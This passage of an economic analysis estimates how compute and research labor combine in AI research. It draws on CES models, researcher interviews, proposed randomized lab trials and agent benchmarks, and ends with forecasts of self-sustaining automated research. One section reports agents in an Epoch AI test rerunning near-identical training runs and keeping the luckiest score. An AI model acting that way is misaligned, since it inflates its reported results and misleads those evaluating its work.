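Suppose that K, L and X all equal 1 today. With unlimited coders the labor term vanishes, and throughput approaches γ^(1/ρ). With unlimited compute it approaches (1−γ)^(1/ρ). If a respondent thinks that unlimited coders would make research 15 times as fast and unlimited compute would make it 1,000 times as fast, then γ = 15^ρ and 1−γ = 1,000^ρ. The two weights must sum to 1:

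15^ρ + 1,000^ρ = 1

The solution is ρ = −0.155, which gives a γ of 0.66.

The question about a tenth of the compute then determines m. If research would be 2.8 times slower:

[0.66 × 10^(0.155m) + 0.34]^(1/−0.155) = 1/2.8

This gives an m of 0.65. Estimating the labor exponent, n, requires a separate judgment about how adding coders compares with speeding them up. If four times as many coders would achieve as much as the current ones working twice as fast, n is 0.5.

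The answers 15, 1,000 and 2.8 are illustrative, chosen to reproduce the model's published values. They imply that 1% more compute would speed up research by about 0.43% today, and 1% more coding labor by about 0.17%. Compute's share of the total is 0.71, close to the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget.

The model's 90% interval for the effect of unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times today's speed. The table shows what each end would imply if the other two answers stayed the same.

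| Speed with unlimited coders | γ | ρ | m | Speed with 100 times the coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.83 | −0.26 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| 15 times | 0.66 | −0.155 | 0.65 | 2.0 times |
| 201 times | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.78 | 2.6 times |

Estimates of the ceiling that differ by a factor of 100 imply only a twofold difference for a lab with 100 times as many coders. So even an accurate measurement at 100 times today's labor would leave the ceiling very uncertain.

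The question about unlimited coders has no finite answer if taken literally. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks, points out that infinitely many workers could replace the chips by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Anyone who gives a finite answer must be ruling out some kinds of substitution, and two respondents may rule out different ones.

### Whose judgment is it?

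The model's developers say that only some of its parameters are based on data and the others are "intuitive guesses". They let users of the model's website replace these guesses with their own. For research taste, they also used a survey with 12 respondents, which one developer advised treating with great caution. They assume that a researcher in the top 0.1% has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

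Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the developers, had earlier surveyed eight AI researchers. According to Forethought, the researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its top employee instead of its median one. That guess is about talent, and doubling a lab's staff could have a much smaller effect because most new hires are not as good as its best people.

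Work on the model in 2026 has not supplied the missing measurements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found the model's conclusions fairly robust to simplification. In METR's version, the predicted date depends mostly on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how fast automation proceeds, and the other parameters have modest effects. Because the forecast barely changes with how compute and labor are combined, it can't show whether the modelers combined them correctly. A later update by Kokotajlo used the present speedup from AI coding tools as a direct input. The median guess for that speedup was 2, which is again a judgment about labor alone.

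### Forethought's interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine their company replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, equally skilled and thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The scenario resembles the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which also has 30 times as many agents as human researchers and a 30-fold speedup, but only for coding.

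Each researcher first chose a past project that had taken at least a month and estimated how long it would take in the scenario. The interviewer then asked how quickly the company would make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years. The interviewer also asked how much the copies could gain from specific improvements, such as avoiding bugs or running smaller experiments. The table shows the answers as speedups.

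| Researcher | Past project | Overall progress | Gain from smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth, 3 times over 30 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth | More than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times over 60 years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, about 3 times over 10 | "Massively speeds things up" |
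| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times over 10 | 15% to 20% |

Forethought summarizes the overall speedup as 2 to 20 times. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments, and one said their experiments already had to queue for compute.

If the elasticity of progress to labor stayed constant over a 900-fold increase in labor, speedups of 2 and 20 would imply elasticities of 0.10 and 0.44. A λ of 0.6 and the 0.33 labor share from OpenAI's budget would give an elasticity of 0.20 and a speedup of about 3.9. The AI Futures Model gives 3.8 for the same increase in coding labor with no change in taste. Both speedups fall within the range from the interviews, but that range is wide enough to include very different ones too.

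The researchers disagreed widely about the gain from running experiments at smaller scales, with answers from 5% to tenfold. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ differ over a similar question, whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. The researchers have direct experience of frontier work, but their answers don't settle that question. One interviewee noted that some techniques may work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2.

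The answers also concern overall capability, which depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, and that these keep growing at the same pace. Algorithmic progress would then have to be 3 times faster to double the pace of overall progress, and 39 times faster to increase it 20-fold. The interviews may therefore understate how much the researchers thought labor could speed up algorithmic progress.

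Other features of the interviews probably pushed the answers up. Forethought recruited the five researchers through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress. The interviewer also asked about ways around each bottleneck and suggested several possible gains, but didn't similarly suggest new obstacles. One researcher said, unprompted, that extra workers might create work for each other and slow the whole project down.

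Forecasters who don't work at labs seem less confident of a large speedup. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The median probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. These figures reflect doubts both about whether AI will be able to do the research and about how much the extra labor would help, so they don't measure the value of either input.

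### A survey for managers

As a cheap substitute for experiments, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking about smaller hypothetical changes, which are closer to what respondents know. Labs would ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with twice both.

Call the three answers a, b and c, each as a multiple of the current speed of progress. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, so c equals 2^λ, and λ is the base-2 logarithm of c. The answers about a single input give the split between compute and labor:

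εK ≈ ln b / (ln a + ln b)

Suppose a manager answers 1.2 for researchers, 1.35 for compute and 1.6 for both. Then λ is 0.68 and εK is about 0.62. Unlike the cost-share method, this method doesn't assume that the lab chose the cheapest mix. Suppose a lab spent two thirds of its research budget on chips, but its managers' answers implied an εK of 0.3. That would be evidence that the lab had a poor mix or faced limits on hiring.

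Comparing a·b with c gives the elasticity of substitution, σ. Under Cobb-Douglas, a·b equals c. If compute and labor are complements, doubling both achieves more than the two separate gains multiplied together, so c is larger than a·b. In the example, a·b is 1.62 and c is 1.6, and Kmenta's approximation gives a σ of about 1.2. If the manager had answered 1.7 for doubling both, σ would be about 0.6. An answer of 1.5 would be impossible in a CES model.

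If a manager rounds to the nearest tenth, substitutes could therefore look like complements. Averaging many answers would remove random rounding errors but not shared habits, such as a reluctance to give a large number for the last question. Kwa's guesses for Anthropic cover only the first two questions, so they can't be used to estimate σ.

The survey measures λ only if managers think about the speed of progress soon after the change. Over several years, ideas become harder to find, so their answers would reflect both λ and β. The survey question should also be about progress rather than the amount of work done, because METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found that estimates of speed and of value differ.

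### A lab with slow staff

In a reply to Forethought's essay, a critic of strong complementarity imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens, whose brains work ten times more slowly than ours and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The critic thought this company might make progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, staff who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should speed up progress about tenfold, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better labor stopped exactly at OpenAI's present level.

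*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) develops the argument with three companies that use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Typical range at a frontier lab | World's best 100 |
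| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. From this, the essay argues that AutomatedCorp should make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and its best guess is 20 times as much.

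The inference fails if compute and labor are complements, because a shortage of one input then hurts more than an abundance of it helps. The essay acknowledges this with the example of a wheat farm, where losing 99% of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much water would add little. The next table applies the CES function to the three companies, using a γ of 0.67 and the essay's allowance for duplicated work. It leaves out differences in talent.

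| ρ | NormalCorp's progress relative to SlowCorp's | AutomatedCorp's progress relative to NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 times | 5.4 times |
| −0.2 | 9.7 times | 3.3 times |
| −0.4 | 18 times | 2.3 times |

Someone could accept that SlowCorp would achieve only a tenth as much as NormalCorp and still expect AutomatedCorp to achieve little more than three times as much as NormalCorp. Judging SlowCorp to be badly handicapped is mild evidence for complementarity, since the handicap would be smaller under Cobb-Douglas. Differences in talent could raise both ratios, but the two would still be asymmetric.

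The essay's main reply to the wheat example is that neither input has stopped being useful since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, even though compute for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for low values of ρ. If research labor grew by three and a half orders of magnitude over that period and compute's elasticity is now 0.67, then with ρ at −0.4, labor's elasticity in 2012 would have been about 0.02. Doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by only about 1%. With ρ at −0.1, labor's elasticity would have been a more believable 0.18.

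Davidson found this argument persuasive against a simple CES model of compute and labor, and took it as further support for a ρ above −0.2. But the argument is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier experiments, because training runs grew along with experiment compute. Davidson guessed that effective labor grew only about tenfold relative to the number of these experiments. With ρ at −0.4, the elasticity for experiments would then have risen from about 0.45 to 0.67, and nobody could rule out that change from memory.

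Davidson then used the slow staff to argue against this version too. If frontier experiments and labor were strong complements, the aliens would have far more compute than they could use and would never want more. Davidson doubted this, because they could use extra compute to search automatically through network designs or to run every test at full scale. Evolution produced intelligence with no researchers. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version, but not a decisive one, because a defender could accept that more chips would be useless to the aliens.

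The argument counts against compute and labor being nearly perfect complements, as in Whitfill and Wu's estimate of −0.10 for σ, but not against their being moderate complements. If ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of 0.71, a lab with a tenth of the labor would still have an elasticity of about 0.45 for frontier experiments. Its staff would want more chips, even though a real lab with unlimited labor would soon hit a ceiling.

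The alien thought experiment also shows only that compute may stay useful when labor is scarce, while forecasts of automated research depend on whether labor stays useful when compute is scarce. A CES function links the two through ρ, but they may not be linked this way in real research. The critic who proposed the aliens suggested that more compute might always help, while the gain from labor eventually levels off. In that case, the aliens would want more chips, and AutomatedCorp would still fall short of expectations.

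Readers of the essay also objected that today's methods suit a ratio of chips to researchers something like NormalCorp's. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, compared with 625,000 at SlowCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. A company that suddenly found itself in SlowCorp's position would struggle, but if the whole field had always had so many chips and so few people, it would have automated its experiments long ago. These readers thought the fair comparison was with that field, though one admitted to having no idea what it would look like.

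AutomatedCorp would have to adapt as well, but it would have plenty of labor to do so. The essay's author suggested that it could aim for smaller models, so that more of its experiments would be close to full size. Using a thousandth of the training compute would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson thought this plausible, but asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2.

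### What respondents are in a position to know

Researchers have worked with more and fewer colleagues and chips, so they can compare today's lab with one that has 20% more of either input. But none of them has worked in a lab with 900 times the labor. The AI Futures Model's developers also note that a lab with abundant labor could move into kinds of research that need less compute, which would make current practice a poor guide. Their model leaves this possibility out.

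Complaints about scarce compute are common at AI labs, and people often cite them as evidence of a bottleneck. Davidson used them more carefully, together with the high pay of top researchers, to argue that neither compute nor labor is currently close to worthless. This claim is about output elasticities, which, like cost shares, don't determine the elasticity of substitution (σ). If 10% more chips would help researchers equally in both cases, they would complain as much when compute and labor were substitutes as when they were complements.

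Researchers' complaints about too little compute are a poor guide even to its current value. Labs ration chips among their teams, and researchers don't pay for the chips they request. Anyone would want more of a useful input if it were free, so a queue for chips may mean only that their internal price is zero. A manager who has to give up a hire to get more chips has more reason to compare their value.

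## What experiments could separate the two?

A lab could measure how much compute and labor each contribute by assigning them to research teams at random. Labs normally send chips and people to the projects that look most promising, so the best-equipped teams would often have made more progress anyway. With random assignment, a team's prospects can't affect what it receives. If teams randomly given twice the chips make 30% more progress on average, the extra chips caused the difference, apart from luck, which matters less as the number of teams grows.

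Separate lotteries for chips and people also avoid the collinearity in the historical record, since a team that wins extra chips is no more likely than any other to win extra staff. They avoid the problem of biased technical change too, because all the teams work at the same time with the same tools. Unlike the estimates from budgets and chip prices, this method doesn't assume that the lab spends its money optimally.

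### Four groups of teams

The simplest design is a two-by-two factorial experiment, which varies labor and compute independently. One group of teams keeps its usual staff and chips, a second gets twice the staff, a third gets twice the chips, and a fourth gets twice as much of both. Let a, b and c be the progress of the second, third and fourth groups, each divided by the progress of the first.

| Measurement | What it estimates |
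|---|---|
| ln a / ln 2 (twice the labor) | Elasticity of progress to labor, roughly λ(1−εK) |
| ln b / ln 2 (twice the compute) | Elasticity of progress to compute, roughly λεK |
| ln c / ln 2 (twice both) | λ |
| c/(a·b) | Substitution: above 1 for complements, below 1 for substitutes |

The algebra is the same as for a survey of managers, with measured progress in place of opinions.

### How many teams would it take?

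The table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5.

| Research labor | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 10 | 35 |

Only changes much larger than a doubling can reveal σ.

The number of teams needed also depends on how much their results vary. Suppose progress is proportional to effort, and the logarithm of a team's progress has a standard deviation, s, of 0.5. A team one standard deviation above average then makes about 65% more progress than a typical one. Each group needs about 15.7·s²/d² teams to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in average log progress between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Doubling labor raises log progress by about 0.35, so 33 teams per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting its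 effect.

To estimate σ, the lab has to compare all four groups, which doubles the number of teams needed in each group for a given d, where d is the logarithm of c/(a·b). The next table shows the number needed to tell a σ of 0.71 from a σ of 1.

| Change in each input | c/(a·b) if σ = 0.71 | Teams per group | Total teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.05 | 3,300 | 13,000 |
| 4 times | 1.21 | 210 | 840 |
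| 10 times | 1.69 | 29 | 116 |

No lab has 13,000 research teams, but one could conceivably have 116 small ones. Estimating the current split between compute and labor would take even fewer. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, ten times the compute would multiply progress by 2.1 if compute's elasticity were 0.33 and by 4.7 if it were 0.67. An experiment with about eight teams per group could distinguish between these two cases.

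These numbers are optimistic. If λ is 0.6, the differences in log progress shrink by 40%, and the number of teams needed rises from 116 to about 320. If the standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the number needed quadruples. Research results may well vary that much, since a few discoveries account for much of the gains. Most teams would find nothing comparable to the transformer in a trial of a few months, and some would find nothing at all. A lab could reduce the noise by comparing each team with its own earlier record, or by moving teams between groups from one project to the next.

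### What would it cost?

Suppose the lab uses teams of one and ten researchers, and that a researcher and the compute for one researcher each cost about $250,000 for three months. A trial with 29 teams in each group would involve 638 researchers and cost about $320 million. That is about 3% of what Josh You estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Much of this money would not be wasted, because the teams would still produce research. The loss comes from their poor mix of inputs. Under Cobb-Douglas, ten researchers with one researcher's share of chips would produce 3.2 units of effort, while the same money split evenly between researchers and chips would produce 5.5.

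In an experiment that assigns teams many or few chips by lottery, keeping the groups separate might be harder than paying for them. Teams in one lab share ideas, so a discovery by a team with many chips soon helps teams with few, which makes the measured effect of chips too small. Teams that lose the lottery may also borrow chips or ask colleagues for help.

Labor is also hard to control now that most researchers work with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their records of working time had become unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If a lab can't tell how long a person spent on a project, it can't be sure that two teams used the same amount of labor.

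### Proposals for randomized budgets

Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much innovation each budget produces. This would estimate the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, but not labor's elasticity or σ unless the experimenters also varied the number of researchers.

They also suggested testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The results would help choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, whose disagreement depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Other experiments would measure how much progress comes from better data, which Patel and Han have since studied at small scale.

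Cunningham and colleagues proposed an experiment in which labs give teams random amounts of both labor and experiment compute. They called it expensive and suggested using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost.

Running the experiment with agents instead of people could cost much less. Suppose the smaller amount of each input costs $500 per run and the larger amount costs $5,000. Twenty-nine runs in each of the four groups would then cost about $640,000, one five-hundredth of the cost with people. A lab can also start every run from the same code and use identical agents, which removes differences in talent, and it can increase the number of agents a hundredfold.

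### METR's expenditure horizon

The best-documented measurements of what AI agents achieve with a research budget come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR (2026) argued that public contests like this are useful because their long record of contributions gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took.

METR (2026) used the speedrun in July to compare people and agents on the same budget. It interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements, which together took about 140 hours and reduced training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution, then raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

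Agents based on six AI models then tried to improve a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and chips, with continuous access to 32 Nvidia H100s. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. Their gains rose roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each additional dollar bought less.

METR summarizes each agent's performance with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent achieves as much as people would for the same money. The agent is the better buy only at smaller budgets. The horizons ranged from zero for the two oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but they depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120 if a 1% speedup from human work cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

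The study adds compute and labor together in dollars, so it doesn't separate their contributions. As an agent spends more, it uses both more reasoning and more chips, so the two inputs rise together within each run, as they did in the labs' history. METR noticed informally that agents with more chips in parallel spent their model budget about twice as fast and tried slightly more ambitious experiments than agents with a single machine. It did not randomize the number of chips or measure its effect on the final result.

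Experiments made up a much larger share of the cost for agents than for people. They were 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, which METR attributes partly to its own inefficient setup. The two human contributors, one of whom told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips for 25 records between them, or about $280 a record. The six records they discussed took an average of 24 hours of work each, worth $3,600, so compute was only about 7% of the cost.

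### The apple-picking model

Even if an agent does better than a person with $1,000, a lab can't double the gain by running it twice. METR explains why with what it calls an apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples at different heights. Agents pick the low ones cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach both at a greater cost.

Suppose an algorithm has a hundred possible improvements, and agents of a given generation can find only ten. One agent will soon find most of the ten, leaving few for a second copy to find, while people can keep finding improvements beyond those ten.

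The model predicts that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. It also predicts that earlier human work doesn't change how agents compare with people, since people find both easy and hard improvements. Earlier work by agents, however, should leave later agents less to find, because the easy improvements have already been found. METR's starting point included at least one improvement made by AI, which may have lowered the agents' results.

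A compute bottleneck would produce a similar curve, because extra agents add less and less when compute and labor are complements and the supply of chips is fixed. A four-group trial could show whether compute is the bottleneck or the agents have run out of improvements they can find. Runs with more chips would do much better if compute were the bottleneck, while all four groups would get similar results if the agents had run out of improvements.

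METR's agents had plenty of chips for such a small model, which favors the apple-picking explanation. The kind of work they did also favors it. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, but most changed the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though some were good enough to accept.

Newer models seem to do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in a related contest to improve the optimizer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in the first day and 81.7% after almost nine days. Here too, the agent's work and its use of chips increased together, so the improvement over time doesn't show which mattered.

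### Epoch AI's automation test

Tuning an existing program is a narrower task than inventing a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to develop a new way of training a model after pre-training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that the agents had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars.

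Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method produced no gain. Two later models failed to match the human method even though their training data probably included it, which suggests that implementing ideas was a problem as well as finding them.

Both agents had the same amount of compute, so the test can't show how much more they would have achieved with 30,000 GPU-hours, or whether a better model could have done as well with 300. The case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* have the same limitation. Those agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of compute on the research questions from two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

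Epoch AI's test also exposed a problem for any trial that varies compute. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest result. An agent with more chips can do this more often, so compute would appear to improve research even if no agent had discovered anything. If the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 identical runs will on average be 1.5 points too high, and the best of 100 will be 2.5 points too high.

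The remedy is to rerun each final method. METR reran every solution with claimed progress at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared.

### Trials that changed one input

Induction Labs came closer to varying compute in FrontierML, a set of 21 long research tasks released in October 2026. The same agents attempted the tasks with budgets of $10, $50 or $200. According to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026), the score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 45.4 on the smallest budget to 52.4 on the middle one and 58.8 on the largest. Between the smallest and largest budgets, Kimi K3.1 Pro improved only from 25.5 to 29.6.

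Increasing the budget twentyfold raised the stronger model's score by 30% and the weaker model's by 16%. If scores were proportional to research effort, this would suggest that compute and labor are complements, because the stronger model, which represents better labor, gained more from the extra resources. But a benchmark score has no natural scale, and a different way of scoring could reverse the pattern. The money also paid for data and for calls to other AI models, so a larger budget could buy more labor as well as more compute.

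METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomized the quality of AI assistance. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, so they progressed 1.8 times as fast.

The historical record lacks this kind of independent change in labor, though the comparison is between two AI models and doesn't measure the value of having AI at all. Adding a second lottery for compute budgets would turn the pilot into a factorial trial. None of the trials described here varied labor and compute independently, so none can estimate σ.

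### From small trials to frontier labs

A full training run in the speedrun takes less than 90 seconds on eight chips and costs well under a dollar, so it is not surprising that ideas were scarcer than compute. METR notes that a frontier lab may need millions of dollars of training compute to find out how well a new pre-training algorithm works, so the same trial could yield a much larger elasticity for compute there.

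Running the trial at several model sizes would show whether compute's elasticity rises with scale, and the trend might be worth extrapolating. Larger tests are already in preparation. OpenRSI, an open research project, lists sample tasks that take about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run. At $2 per H100-hour, a hundred runs of the largest task would cost about $4 million. But these runs are still far smaller than frontier training runs, and as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge, only a few organizations could test innovations at full scale.

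Agents are also imperfect stand-ins for people. A hundred copies of one model are likely to have more similar ideas than a hundred researchers with different training and interests, so adding agents may help less than adding people. The value of extra agents is more relevant than the value of extra people to a forecast about automated research, but it changes with each new model. A trial with agents wouldn't show how much of past progress came from human researchers.

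Some effects take longer to appear than any trial is likely to last. The return to research depends on β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. If efficiency triples each year, it rises by about a third in three months. If β were 0.4, that rise would slow further growth by only about 10%, which would be hard to detect in noisy results. METR's speedrun data cover a longer period, in which training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. The labor needed for each 1% speedup hardly changed, which implies a β near zero, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

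Teams also need time to adapt. Researchers who suddenly have a tenth of their usual chips will at first try to continue the same projects. After a year, they might have switched to questions that need less compute or become better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. A short trial would miss these adjustments, making compute and labor look more complementary than they are in the long run.

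### The case against experiments

One reader of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as how much data models need and whether they can keep learning after training. Such work would help predict when AI can replace researchers, but it wouldn't show how much the replacements could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

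Another critic argued from the apple-picking model that experiments in the next year or two will show diminishing returns, because they will use agents that can do only part of AI research and will run out of improvements within reach. Agents that could do all of it might not face that limit, and forecasts of explosive progress mostly concern such agents. A disappointing result from the near-term experiments would therefore be weak evidence about what those agents could do.

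This is a strong objection to extrapolating from METR's or Epoch AI's results. It is weaker against a trial that randomizes compute among human teams, because that trial would measure compute's present elasticity. Forecasters already use this elasticity, but they currently take it from rough estimates of one company's budget.

σ is also hard to estimate statistically. If γ is 0.5, unlimited labor could raise research effort at most 5.5-fold when σ is 0.71 and 32-fold when σ is 0.83. But ten times the labor would raise it 2.4-fold in the first case and 2.8-fold in the second, and an experiment would need about 470 teams to tell these apart under the earlier assumptions. A hundredfold increase in labor would make the difference easier to see, but only agents could supply that much. The critic who expected little from present-day experiments still wanted labs to build the capacity to run them,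 so that labs could repeat the trials cheaply once agents can do all of the research.

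## Which forecasts depend on the answer?

No lab has published the results of a trial like this, so forecasters have to assume a split between compute and labor. The assumption doesn't matter if chips and staff keep growing as they have, because the historical trend already includes the effects of both. It does affect the forecast if growth in one of them slows down or speeds up. It matters most in forecasts where AI systems supply unlimited research labor while the stock of chips stays fixed.

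### When compute and labor grow together

All values of compute's elasticity, εK, that fit past progress give the same forecast if compute and labor keep growing at their past rates, or if both rates change by the same proportion. For example, if a lab's compute and staff each grew half as fast in logarithmic terms, research effort would too, and efficiency would eventually rise about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold, whichever of these values is correct.

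Some forecasts of accelerating progress belong to this group. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models earn more money, which companies spend on more chips for training, experiments and AI research assistants. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies. It can speed up progress even if compute and labor are strong complements, because the supply of compute keeps growing. The loop is slower than one that runs through software alone, because it requires manufacturing more chips.

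### When compute growth slows

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agents complete 50% of the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to this trend if labs could no longer expand their compute as quickly.

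In their main model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate gK, then:

growth of time horizon = η·(1 + r)·gK

Here η is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the return to research. The whole right side is multiplied by gK, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

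Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A system that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

An appendix adds labor to the model. If staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth of compute halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix gives labor a weight of 0.67, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate for compute, but the mistake has little effect on the result. With compute growing at a logarithmic rate of 1.3 a year, the reduction is 43% with the printed weights and 47% with the corrected ones.

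The next table repeats the calculation with Ho and Whitfill's higher figure for staff growth, 2.3-fold a year, and with r in each row chosen to fit the historical trend.

| Compute's elasticity, εK | Fall in horizon growth if staff growth continues | Fall if staff growth also halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 37% | 50% |
| 0.67 | 44% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The slowdown would reduce the growth by more than a quarter even if experiment compute contributed nothing to better algorithms, because larger training runs also improve models directly. Whitfill and colleagues think the last column is plausible, since the same investors pay for chips and staff.

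The dates are less reliable than the percentages. The forecast assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. In a tentative extrapolation of this faster trend, the horizon reaches research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. Unless compute growth more than doubled at the same time, something else, possibly AI labor, must have contributed to the faster trend.

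The forecast also assumes that η stays constant as training runs grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. Horizons rose steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the highest compute levels. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

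### When only labor grows

The split between compute and labor matters far more if AI systems take over the research while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better algorithms would then let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. This progress is self-sustaining if it keeps speeding up without any growth in compute or human staff.

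Suppose AI does all the research labor, so that L rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. With a Cobb-Douglas function and fixed compute, the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ(1−εK) − β)

The growth rate rises over time if λ(1−εK) is greater than β, which is the same as:

(1−εK)·r > 1

The left-hand side is the return to labor alone. With growth rates of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, this return is 1.29 if εK is 0 and 0.32 if εK is 0.67. It falls below 1 when εK exceeds about 0.16.

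Two labs with the same history could therefore progress at very different rates in the future. Suppose each suddenly gets a hundred times its present labor from AI, with λ at 0.6. In a lab where εK is 0, progress at first becomes 16 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency then makes it 10% faster. In a lab where εK is 0.67, progress at first becomes 2.5 times as fast, but each doubling of efficiency then slows it by about 26%, so it returns to its original pace once efficiency has risen about eightfold.

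Nearly all the estimates of εK from budgets, published papers and researchers' judgments lie well above 0.16, and even the lowest, 0.20 for the American research services industry, is slightly above it. But the crossing point itself depends on how fast efficiency has been growing:

crossing point = (gA − gL) / (gA + gK − gL)

| Past efficiency gain per year | Progress accelerates if εK is below |
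|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Never |
| 3-fold | 0.16 |
| 10-fold | 0.53 |
| 50-fold | 0.70 |

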